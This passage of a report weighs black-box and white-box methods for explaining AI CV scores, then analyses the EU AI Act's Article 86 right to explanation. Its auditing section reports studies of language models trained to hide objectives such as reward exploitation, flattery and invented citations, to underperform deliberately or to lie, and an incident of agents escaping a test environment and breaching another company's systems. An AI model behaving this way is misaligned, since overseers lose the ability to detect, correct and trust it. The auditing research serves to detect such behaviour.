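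A vendor whose model isn't on the list would have to train its own transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger job would take eight such chips about 20 days. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest open-weight models are far bigger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights. Neuron methods may narrow this gap, since Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3 without training a dictionary.

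A dictionary trained on the original model may not fit the vendor's fine-tuned version well. Providers can also discontinue hosted services. Goodfire offered an interface and an API for inspecting and steering Llama 3 with SAEs but deprecated both in February 2026, according to a notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

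## Whether internal access gives better explanations

The methods that use weights and activations take more skill, time and hardware than editing a CV and scoring it again. Their benefit depends on the question the vendor needs to answer.

### Two scorers that agree on every test

The main argument for white-box access is that test results alone can't establish how a model produced them. Suppose two tools score applicants for a laboratory job. The first gives 75 points to every CV that lists a required certificate and 45 to the rest. The second gives 75 points to applicants with a postcode in one district and 45 to everyone else. The vendor tries both on 200 past CVs. All the certificate holders live in that district, near the only college that teaches the course, and none of the other applicants do, so the tools agree on all 200 CVs.

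The vendor can tell these two tools apart with one more query, which changes a certificate holder's address to another district. The first tool still returns 75, while the second returns 45. But a third tool might go by the certificate unless the applicant lives outside the district and has a foreign degree. The query would miss that exception if the applicant studied locally. However many CVs the vendor tests, a tool could still have a postcode rule that affects only untested CVs.

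The number of such rules is enormous. If a CV has $n$ segments that the vendor can keep or delete, and the tool returns only pass or fail, then the number of possible tools that fit the results of $q$ different tests is

$$2^{\,2^n - q}$$

With 20 segments and 10,000 tests, the exponent is still 1,038,576. Casper and colleagues state the general principle that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

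Those assumptions can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, though. If each segment adds a fixed number of points regardless of the rest of the CV, 21 queries are enough to work out the score of all 1,048,576 versions. SPEX relies on a weaker assumption, that only a few interactions matter. Random sampling also gives some assurance. If the vendor changes the postcodes of 300 randomly chosen applicants and no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that the same change would affect fewer than about 1% of similar applicants, but it can't exclude a rule that affects one in a thousand.

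Some computations can't be detected from a model's outputs. For example, a model that scores applicants might subtract 10 points for a postcode in an early layer and add them back in a later one. No query would reveal the subtraction, because it wouldn't change any applicant's score. The subtraction could start to affect scores if a new prompt or further training disturbed the second step.

The argument therefore applies to questions about how the model computes a score and about CVs unlike any the vendor has tested, but not to an applicant's question about which change would have altered the decision. The vendor can answer that by making the change and scoring the CV again, with enough repeats to average out randomness. This works even though many other models would have returned the same two scores, because the applicant was scored only by this one.

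### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues discuss explanation as one purpose of an audit, alongside finding risks. They argue that black-box methods often fail to identify which input features cause an output, that a dishonest provider can manipulate these methods, and that models' accounts of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful. White-box access makes gradient-based methods possible and allows explanations in terms of concepts inside the model as well as words in the input.

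The objection that methods without internal access don't identify causes applies to SHAP, as the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows, but not to tests that change the input and measure how the output changes. The theorem also covers integrated gradients, which require internal access, so the ability to compute gradients is a weak reason to want that access.

The argument about concepts is better. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which it doesn't, but it might still do so in others. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model couldn't adapt in this way. For the CV tool, a vendor could run the same check on an attribute that the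 CV doesn't state, such as ethnicity. The check wouldn't work for the postcode, which is in the text and so almost certainly in the activations. A classifier might also fail because it is a poor one, even though the activations contain the attribute.

Internal access can also help when a system has several parts. For example, a filter might remove certain CVs before they reach the language model, and someone who sees only the final score can't study the filter separately. The vendor already can because it built the system, so the employer or an outside auditor has more to gain from internal access.

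### The case for testing outputs

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum every auditor should have, mainly because query results definitely describe the system under audit, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, an employer's past decisions may show a habit of rejecting people from certain districts, but a tool trained on those decisions may not have learned it. Scoring the same CV with two different postcodes shows how the tool itself responds.

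They also list practical advantages. The provider keeps its algorithm and data private, the same test works on different models and still works after an update, and tests cost less than a study of the internals. An auditor can also test invented cases before any real applicant sends a CV.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, and compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. Suppose the presumption is that postcodes make no difference. The vendor scores 100 pairs of CVs that differ only in postcode, and the decisions differ in 16 pairs. If one district does better in 13 of these, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. A court or regulator using a 5% threshold would reject the presumption, but one using a 1% threshold would not. Even with access to the weights, someone has to choose the threshold and decide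 whether the applicant must disprove fairness or the vendor must prove it.

Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that queries may not provide what a person needs for legal recourse. The two papers agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but they differ over how often an auditor needs more. Cen and Alur think that full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

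### Head-to-head tests

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in which four teams investigated a language model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. Its hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewards answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only API access, while the successful approach used the model's weights and training data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

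This is evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show that access to the weights helped. The teams with deeper access had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data for suspicious material requires no knowledge of the model's internals. One unsuccessful team is also a small sample. In another blind exercise that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

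AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the behaviour. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times on each model with each set.

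| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Agent supplies the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Researchers steer activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the three techniques succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no better than ordinary chat. How easily the agent could use a tool therefore mattered as much as the kind of access the tool had to the model.

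White-box tools helped with some models. Half of the 56 models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. Among the document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. With the stronger training, white-box tools did worse than chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool, white-box or otherwise, beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

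Internal tools helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one such model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders revealed active features related to AI governance, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared in the model's answers. Two of the black-box tools did better than the autoencoders, with 15 of 16. In another model, which wrote fake solutions to programming problems, the autoencoders also revealed relevant features, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

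These results don't prove that black-box tools are better in general. The best tool did particularly well on models trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles that training. All the main results come from one base model, and a more capable agent might make better use of internal tools. The black-box access here is also broader than many customers get. A closed API that always applies its own chat format may not let customers have the model continue plain text or write the user's next message.

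Medical risk models are closer to the CV tool, because they also turn facts about a person into a score. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict who would die within a month. For one network, they altered the training data so that many deaths among women farmers over 65 went unrecorded. The network then underestimated the risk for this group, about 4% of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find the problem using a tool for running calculations, through which it could access either the network's weights or only its predictions.

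It identified the group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. On a network trained on accurate records, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without. A simple program that searched combinations of characteristics found nearly the same group in under a second, although the researchers had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

The networks had at most 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, so a few thousand queries could cover their behaviour well. A language model has billions of weights, and an input such as a CV can contain almost any text. The study still shows that access to the weights may not help when queries are easy to run, outputs are exact and the inputs have a simple structure. However, Astra needed the weights to correct the network by editing it, and the edit also changed the predictions for other patients.

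### Where extra access made the difference

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from internal access, from more queries and from a larger analysis program. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied these resources separately in three tasks.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. With a reasonably large analysis program, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs. An employer that wants to know whether the CV tool favours men should therefore test it on more CVs before asking for its activations.

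The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, here the chance that the auditor rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries they made. On average, AUROC rose by 0.08 when they saw the model's raw score, by 0.06 when they saw the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 when they saw the layer nearest the input. A full set of activations that fits the input is harder to invent than a plausible answer. An applicant's lawyer or a regulator therefore has good reason to want internal access when they have grounds to distrust the vendor.

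In the third task, auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no activations. With activations from one layer, they scored 0.92 from only 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing. But even with full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditors hadn't trained on. A vendor shouldn't expect such a detector to catch false reasons for CV scores without testing it on CV scores. The detector may also miss some unfaithful reasons because an unfaithful reason isn't necessarily a lie.

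### From a hidden trait to one decision

The blind audit and AuditBench both tested for a model's general tendencies, but an applicant wants to know about one decision. Like the biases found by the automated search, a finding that the CV tool marks down a certain district doesn't explain why one applicant scored 41. The vendor still has to rescore that applicant's CV with a different postcode to see whether the district affected the result.

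One decision also does not show a general tendency. If changing the postcode raises this applicant's score to 58, the vendor knows that the postcode affected this score, but not whether it affects other applicants' scores.

An audit can still improve individual explanations by showing which changes are worth testing. The AuditBench agent used the autoencoders this way, getting a possible topic from the features and confirming it with ordinary questions. For the CV tool, someone with access to the activations might notice a feature for military service and then score CVs with that entry removed. A list of ten guesses, one of which may be right, gives the vendor a useful start, but it doesn't help the applicant until someone has tested it.

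### Internal analysis without releasing the weights

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access to a model's internals. For de facto white-box access, an auditor could send analysis programs to the provider through a special API, or develop them on a mock model with mock data and have the provider run them on the real model and data. Auditors could also work at the provider's offices under confidentiality agreements. International nuclear inspection, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, is a precedent for on-site access.

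For the CV tool, the vendor might send the provider 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in a mention of parental leave. The provider would patch activations from one version of each CV into the other and report the average share of the score difference that this restored at each layer. The vendor would learn where the effect passes through the network without receiving any weights. More detailed results would be riskier to share, because an outsider could use some combinations of weights and activations to reconstruct parts of the model. The vendor would also have to trust that the provider analysed the same model that scored the applicants.

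*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes confidential access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the two highest aren't yet feasible. When developers grant access to non-public information, they usually set the terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces, and recommends giving them access similar to an employee's.

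The terms of outside access can be narrow. In August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

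OpenAI began a broader pilot in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants and describes a secure on-site environment and rules on publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control. Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

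OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot was much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

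These programmes examine the safety of the most capable models. They do not serve vendors that need to explain a CV score, so a vendor using a closed model still has only what the ordinary API offers.

### Methods, access and questions

The table gives the least access each method needs. Where it says white-box, de facto white-box access would also be enough.

| Method | Access needed | Question it answers |
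|---|---|---|
| Deleting or replacing one segment | Black-box | How would this CV score with that one change? |
| LIME | Black-box | Which simple weighted sum best imitates the tool near this CV? |
| SHAP | Black-box | How much does each segment add, averaged over every order of adding them? |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Black-box with many repeats, or grey-box | Which combinations of words or segments affect the output most? |
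| Counterfactual search | Black-box | What change would have reversed this decision? |
| Automated bias search | Black-box, plus the written reasoning | Which attributes affect decisions without appearing in the reasoning? |
| Investigation by an AI agent | Black-box; internal tools optional | What general tendencies does the model have? |
| Reason written after the score | Black-box | How does the model justify the score? |
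| Reasoning written before the score | Black-box, if the provider returns it | What text could have influenced the score? |
| Planted hints | Black-box, plus the written reasoning | Does the reasoning mention an influence that changed the answer? |
| Comparing stated reasons with measured effects | Black-box | Do the explanations cite the concepts that matter most? |
| Predicting the next case | Black-box | Does an explanation help a reader foresee the model's answers? |
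| Counterfactual written by the model, then scored | Black-box | Does the model's suggested change alter the result? |
| Comparing explanations for paired applicants | Black-box | Do some groups get fuller or clearer explanations? |
| Replacing or exchanging the reasoning | Control over the reasoning text; grey-box for probabilities | How much of an influence passes through the reasoning? |
| Gradients and integrated gradients | White-box | How sensitive is the score to each token, at this CV or on the way from a baseline? |
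| Probes | White-box | Do the activations contain a given piece of information? |
| Activation and attribution patching | White-box | Where in the network does an effect pass? |
| Editing activations along a direction | White-box | Does the model use a given piece of information in its decisions? |
| Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions | White-box | Which concepts might be active for this CV? |
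| Attribution graphs | White-box | Through what steps might the input lead to the output? |
| Influence functions | White-box and training data | Which training examples probably affected this score most? |
| Retraining without an example | Training data and the means to retrain | How would the score differ if the model had never seen that example? |

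## What the AI Act obliges a deployer to explain

The AI Act does not specify which of these methods an employer must use. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them, and two short phrases describe what the explanation must cover. Whether an employer needs white-box methods to provide it depends on how much those phrases require.

The European Parliament added the Article 86 right to explanation in June 2023. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, says neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained anything similar. It describes the right as the only individual right, strictly speaking, in a law that mostly regulates AI the way the EU regulates product safety. Wendehorst had proposed such rights in an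 earlier study for the same ministry, so she has a stake in reading it broadly. The 2026 amendments didn't change the wording, which is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.

### Who can ask, and about which decisions

The right applies against the deployer, so the applicant who scored 41 writes to the employer, not the vendor or the language model's developer. If a recruitment agency had run the tool and passed on a shortlist, the applicant would probably have to ask the agency. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses, reaches the same conclusion about credit agencies that sell scores to other companies. A deployer outside the EU has the same duty if people use the tool's output in the EU, under Article 2 of the Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital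 Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

The decision must involve a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those in point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure. This excludes the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. CV scoring falls under point 4. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 doesn't cover exempted systems. But the deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid the duty by claiming it used the system only for something minor. The exemption is unlikely to apply to CV scoring, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and rating people's suitability from their personal data is almost certainly profiling.

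The deployer must also have taken the decision "on the basis of the output". Recital 171, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, describes this as a decision based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider test, which covers any use of the output that could by its nature substantially influence the result. They reason that the legislature must have meant the right to reach further than existing data-protection rules on automated decisions. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center takes a similar view and asks whether the output was relevant or merely subordinate. Under any of these tests, the right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The manual also counts preliminary decisions that are essential to the main one, so leaving someone off a shortlist is enough, even if the employer hires someone only weeks later.

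The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree. A decision has legal effects if it creates, ends or changes someone's legal position. A rejected applicant had no contract to lose, so rejection fits better under "similarly significant", and Wendehorst and Dorffner include decisions about interview invitations among their examples. Most commentators think only negative effects count, and on that view an applicant who got the interview couldn't demand an explanation.

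Finally, the affected person must consider that the decision has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. This test is subjective, so the applicant doesn't need to prove discrimination. Under the manual, the request should still describe the impact unless it is obvious. A statement that the eighteen-month gap was parental leave and that the applicant suspects it counted against them would be enough. Lawyers disagree about whether a purely financial loss qualifies.

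### What the explanation has to contain

An applicant who meets these conditions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the AI system's role in the "decision-making procedure", and the "main elements" of the decision. The Act defines neither phrase. The manual turns them into a list, which would look roughly like this for the applicant who scored 41:

| Recommended content | Example |
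|---|---|
| What the system did | It scored 400 CVs against a rubric and ranked them |
| What people did | A recruiter opened the 30 highest-scoring CVs and could have opened others, but did not |
| How much the system contributed (low, medium or high) | High |
| Main reasons and the data behind them | Career gap; the text of the CV and the job description |
| Weight of the criteria | Closing the gap raises the score by about 17 points |
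| How the system works, in outline | A language model compares each CV with the rubric |
| Main effects on the person | No interview; the employer doesn't reuse the score |

According to the manual, the explanation should be one that a layperson can follow and use, with more detail when the consequences are more serious. It doesn't need to include program code or a detailed technical description. The manual's list is a recommendation, and a court may require less.

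Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, propose a more demanding kind of explanation. They say a good one could include the inputs that significantly influenced the decision, the role of the most important features, the rules behind the process and a causal account of the outcome. They think an explanation that only reports statistical associations may not let anyone contest the decision, and they criticise Article 86 for not clearly requiring these elements.

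The Act sets no deadline either. The manual recommends following the data-protection rule, which requires an answer without undue delay and within a month of the request, with more time for particularly complex systems. The employer should answer free of charge, and if it thinks the right doesn't apply, it should explain why.

### Exceptions and overlapping rights

Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions under EU or national law. The manual gives trade secrets as an example, but adds that they can justify limiting an explanation, not refusing one. For instance, the vendor might keep its exact prompt confidential while the employer still tells the applicant that the prompt includes an instruction to favour continuous employment.

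Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This became a bigger limitation in 2025, when the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that data-protection law gives a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Dirutigliano and Baldini worry that the judgment could leave Article 86 applying to little beyond decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. They argue that the two rights should complement each other. The manual recommends treating Article 86 as applicable when in doubt and answering under both laws in one letter. That seems sensible, since an applicant is unlikely to know which law to cite and the two answers would overlap heavily.

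Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does.

### Duties that apply before anyone asks

Article 26 contains duties that determine whether the employer can answer a request under Article 86. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must use them according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions warn that the tool is unreliable for CVs in French, an employer that scores French CVs anyway breaches this duty, whatever it later tells the applicants.

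The employer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the manual's interpretation, the Act requires general supervision of the system, not a detailed check of every decision, so the recruiter doesn't have to read all 400 CVs. But someone must be able to recognise a bad score and overrule it. A recruiter who never sees low-scoring CVs can't do that for the people the tool rejects, and an honest explanation would have to mention this.

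Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. This matters for explanations because testing why a CV scored 41 requires the text that the tool extracted from it, the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the vendor has since replaced the model, rescoring the CV tests a different model from the one that produced the score. The logs may be on the vendor's servers and may not contain all of these details, so when an employer buys the tool, it should agree with the vendor on where the logs are kept and what they record.

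Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty is wider than Article 86 because, as Wendehorst and Dorffner point out, it applies even if the system only assists and the effect on the person is minor. Without this duty, many applicants would never know they had a score to ask about. If an applicant only suspects that an employer used such a system, Wendehorst and Dorffner think the employer should have to give some account of how it decided when objective indications, such as widespread use in the sector, support the suspicion.

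It is less clear whether the employer must also tell applicants that they have a right to an explanation. Dirutigliano and Baldini find no such obligation in the Act. The manual derives one from a broad reading of Article 26(11), and recital 93 supports this reading by stating that deployers should inform people of the right. A sentence about the right in the rejection email would satisfy either view. Employers must separately inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, which would matter if the tool also scored internal candidates.

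### The decision's reasons or the model's reasons

Article 86 has two plausible readings. On a procedural reading, the employer has to describe how it reached the decision: what the tool assessed, what score it gave, how the recruiter used the score and which other considerations counted. On a causal reading, the employer also has to identify what in the CV produced the score.

The wording of Article 86 favours the procedural reading. It refers to the elements of the *decision*, which the deployer takes, and to the system's role in the *procedure*, but doesn't mention reasons for the output. The legislature also placed the duty on the deployer, which often can't see how the system works, and it would be odd to demand information that the deployer usually doesn't have.

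The right's purpose favours the causal reading. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, campaigned for the right and bases its position on this purpose in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations to cover the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. It argues that people need this information to recognise discrimination or a breach of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, and then to complain to the authorities under Article 85.

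Some of BEUC's proposals go beyond Article 86. It wants the Commission to issue guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have a short deadline for giving reasons if they refuse. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain an explanation, which normally means they have to ask. An explanation that let applicants judge the quality of the training data would also need information that few employers have. But BEUC's central argument is persuasive. An explanation is of little use to an applicant deciding whether to complain about discrimination if they can't tell from it whether the career gap counted.

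How far apart the readings are in practice depends on how much the score mattered.

### When the score is one factor among several

Suppose the recruiter reads all 400 CVs with the scores beside them. She rejects the applicant partly because of the score of 41, but mainly because the job involves visiting customers and the applicant has no driving licence. Article 86 might not apply under the wording of recital 171, because the decision didn't rest mainly on the score. It probably would apply under Wendehorst and Dorffner's wider test, since a score shown beside every CV could easily influence the result.

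If the right applies, an explanation under the procedural reading gives the applicant most of what they need. The employer can write that a tool scored the CV 41 out of 100, that a recruiter read the CV herself and gave the score some weight, and that the missing licence weighed more heavily. The employer needs only the score from the model to write this. Under the causal reading, the employer would also need to find out what lowered the score, but a brief account should be enough because the score contributed less to the decision than the missing licence did.

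The phrase "some weight" is the weak point, because recruiters may not know how strongly the score influenced them. The employer can check its records. If recruiters rejected 198 of the last 200 applicants who scored below 50, including many with every qualification the job required, the score was probably close to decisive, and the employer should say so in its explanation.

### When the score decides

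In the original case, the recruiter opens only the 30 CVs with the highest scores. Suppose the lowest of these scores is 72. A purely procedural explanation would be that the tool gave the applicant's CV 41 points, that the recruiter opened only CVs with at least 72, and that nobody read this one. The applicant would learn that no person considered the application, which is worth knowing, but almost nothing about why it was rejected except that its score was too low.

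The causal reading is more convincing here. If the score alone decided the outcome, the main elements of the decision can only be the things that determined the score. If the employer only listed the rubric's criteria, such as experience, qualifications and project management, all 400 applicants would get the same list, and this applicant wouldn't learn which criteria affected their score or whether the model used something that isn't in the rubric.

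The vendor's earlier tests would explain much more. In those tests, closing the career gap raised the score to about 58, while adding project management experience had no effect. A good explanation would include the effect of the gap and omit the tool's printed claim about limited project experience. It should also make clear that the gap lowered the score substantially, but that 58 is still well below the 72 needed for the shortlist, so the applicant would have missed it even without the gap. Omitting this would make the explanation misleading about the decision, even if its account of the score were accurate. To complete the explanation, the vendor could look for a combination of changes that reaches 72, such as no gap and two more years of relevant experience.

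All of this needs only black-box access and enough repeated runs to average out randomness, so even the more demanding reading of Article 86 doesn't generally require white-box methods.

It does require work for each applicant who asks. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* reviews earlier debates and notes that customised explanations may become impractical for systems that make decisions on a large scale. Some scholars suggest giving everyone a general description of the system and adding a specific explanation for decisions above a certain level of risk. An employer could send a general description to all 370 rejected applicants and run individual tests for those who ask. Article 86 seems to permit this, since it gives a right to people who request an explanation, but a general description alone wouldn't satisfy a request.

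### What the employer may be unable to see

The employer may not be able to run the black-box tests. It may be unable to submit edited CVs or repeat a score without paying for another application. It also may not know whether the vendor's software dropped a page before the text reached the model, or whether the prompt contains an instruction about career gaps. The vendor built the software and wrote the prompt, so it can answer these questions without access to the model's weights.

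Other questions may need access to the model's internals. If the applicant alleges that the tool penalised parental leave, and the CV doesn't explain the gap, a test on the text can show the effect of the gap but not whether the model inferred parental leave and used that inference. Probes and edits to the activations could provide evidence about this, but only if the vendor or the model's developer is able and willing to analyse the internals. The applicant may not need that evidence to show discrimination, since a rule against gaps could disadvantage parents whatever the model inferred.

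Dirutigliano and Baldini consider the deployer's lack of knowledge one of Article 86's main defects. They quote the legal scholar Simona Demková, who considers it unrealistic to expect a meaningful explanation from deployers without the provider's involvement. The Act requires providers to supply instructions that help deployers interpret the output, but it doesn't clearly oblige providers to help answer an individual request. Dirutigliano and Baldini think deployers will have to secure that help by contract, which could be hard for a small employer negotiating with a large vendor.

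Article 86 has no exception for deployers that don't understand their own systems. As worded, it requires an employer to give the applicant an explanation even if nobody will help the employer explain the tool. Employers therefore have good reason to agree on support with the vendor before buying, such as a set number of test scores per complaint and a deadline for the vendor's reply.

Dirutigliano and Baldini warn that explanations like the ones the tool prints can appear to satisfy the law without reflecting how the system made its decision. Deployers will be tempted to use them. A letter that repeated the tool's remark about project management would be clear but hardly "meaningful", because an applicant who believed it would have no reason to ask about the gap.

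### Scoring the methods against Article 86

Sovrano and colleagues went further than most commentators and calculated how well common explanation methods suit Article 86. They decided which properties the Article requires and combined their 1-to-5 ratings for those properties. Dividing the ratings by 5 and averaging them gives a score for each of three categories:

$$S = \frac{F + R + C}{3}$$

$F$ is faithfulness, here meaning that the explanation names the features that influenced the output and leaves out those that didn't. $R$ is robustness, which gives stability full weight and resistance to manipulation half weight. $C$ is simplicity, meaning the explanation uses few features. Sovrano and colleagues don't think Article 86 requires a complete account of the model's reasoning. The table applies their formula to their published ratings for five of the methods.

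| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These figures look more precise than they are. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one using the literature. They state that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that didn't test the ratings themselves.

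SHAP's perfect rating for faithfulness is especially doubtful for a CV tool. It assumes exact values, which usually take too much computation for long texts, and SHAP predicted language models' behaviour poorly in the ProxySPEX experiments. SHAP's lead over counterfactuals comes entirely from robustness, since the two methods have the same average on the other two categories. DiCE loses points for instability, which matters less to an applicant than the rating implies. If the vendor rescored the edited CV and confirmed the result, the counterfactual remains true even if another run would have found a different one.

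The study's list of requirements is more useful than its ranking. An employer could check whether any explanation names only factors that affected the score, includes every important one, would come out the same tomorrow, and can be read by the applicant in a minute. The study covers only methods that work on any model, so it doesn't show whether white-box methods would do better.

### Penalties

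Article 99 of the Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of the provisions it lists. The list includes Article 26 but not Article 86. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Employers still can't refuse an explanation without consequence. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 99(1) obliges every member state to provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, which may be fines, warnings or other measures. They accept that a country might rely on claims for damages instead, but only if people can also claim for non-material harm. Otherwise the applicant would have to show a financial loss from not receiving an explanation, which would be very difficult. Because each country chooses its own penalties, the same refusal may lead to a fine in one and a warning in another.

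An employer that doesn't tell applicants about the tool breaches Article 26(11). If the employer also fails to explain its decisions, Wendehorst and Dorffner think an authority could treat that as an aggravating factor when it sets the fine.

A missing explanation doesn't necessarily make the rejection unlawful. Dirutigliano and Baldini point out that the Act regulates how companies develop and use AI systems, while other laws, such as those on employment and discrimination, determine whether a decision was legal. Public authorities have a separate duty to give reasons, and a court may annul their decision if they don't. An applicant rejected by a city council may therefore have a stronger remedy than one rejected by a private company using the same tool.

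### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| General application date of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification, requirements and duties for Annex III systems, including Article 26 | 2 December 2027 |
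| The same rules for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the general date still stands and that the amendment postponed only individual obligations and certain categories of system. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows that date unchanged.

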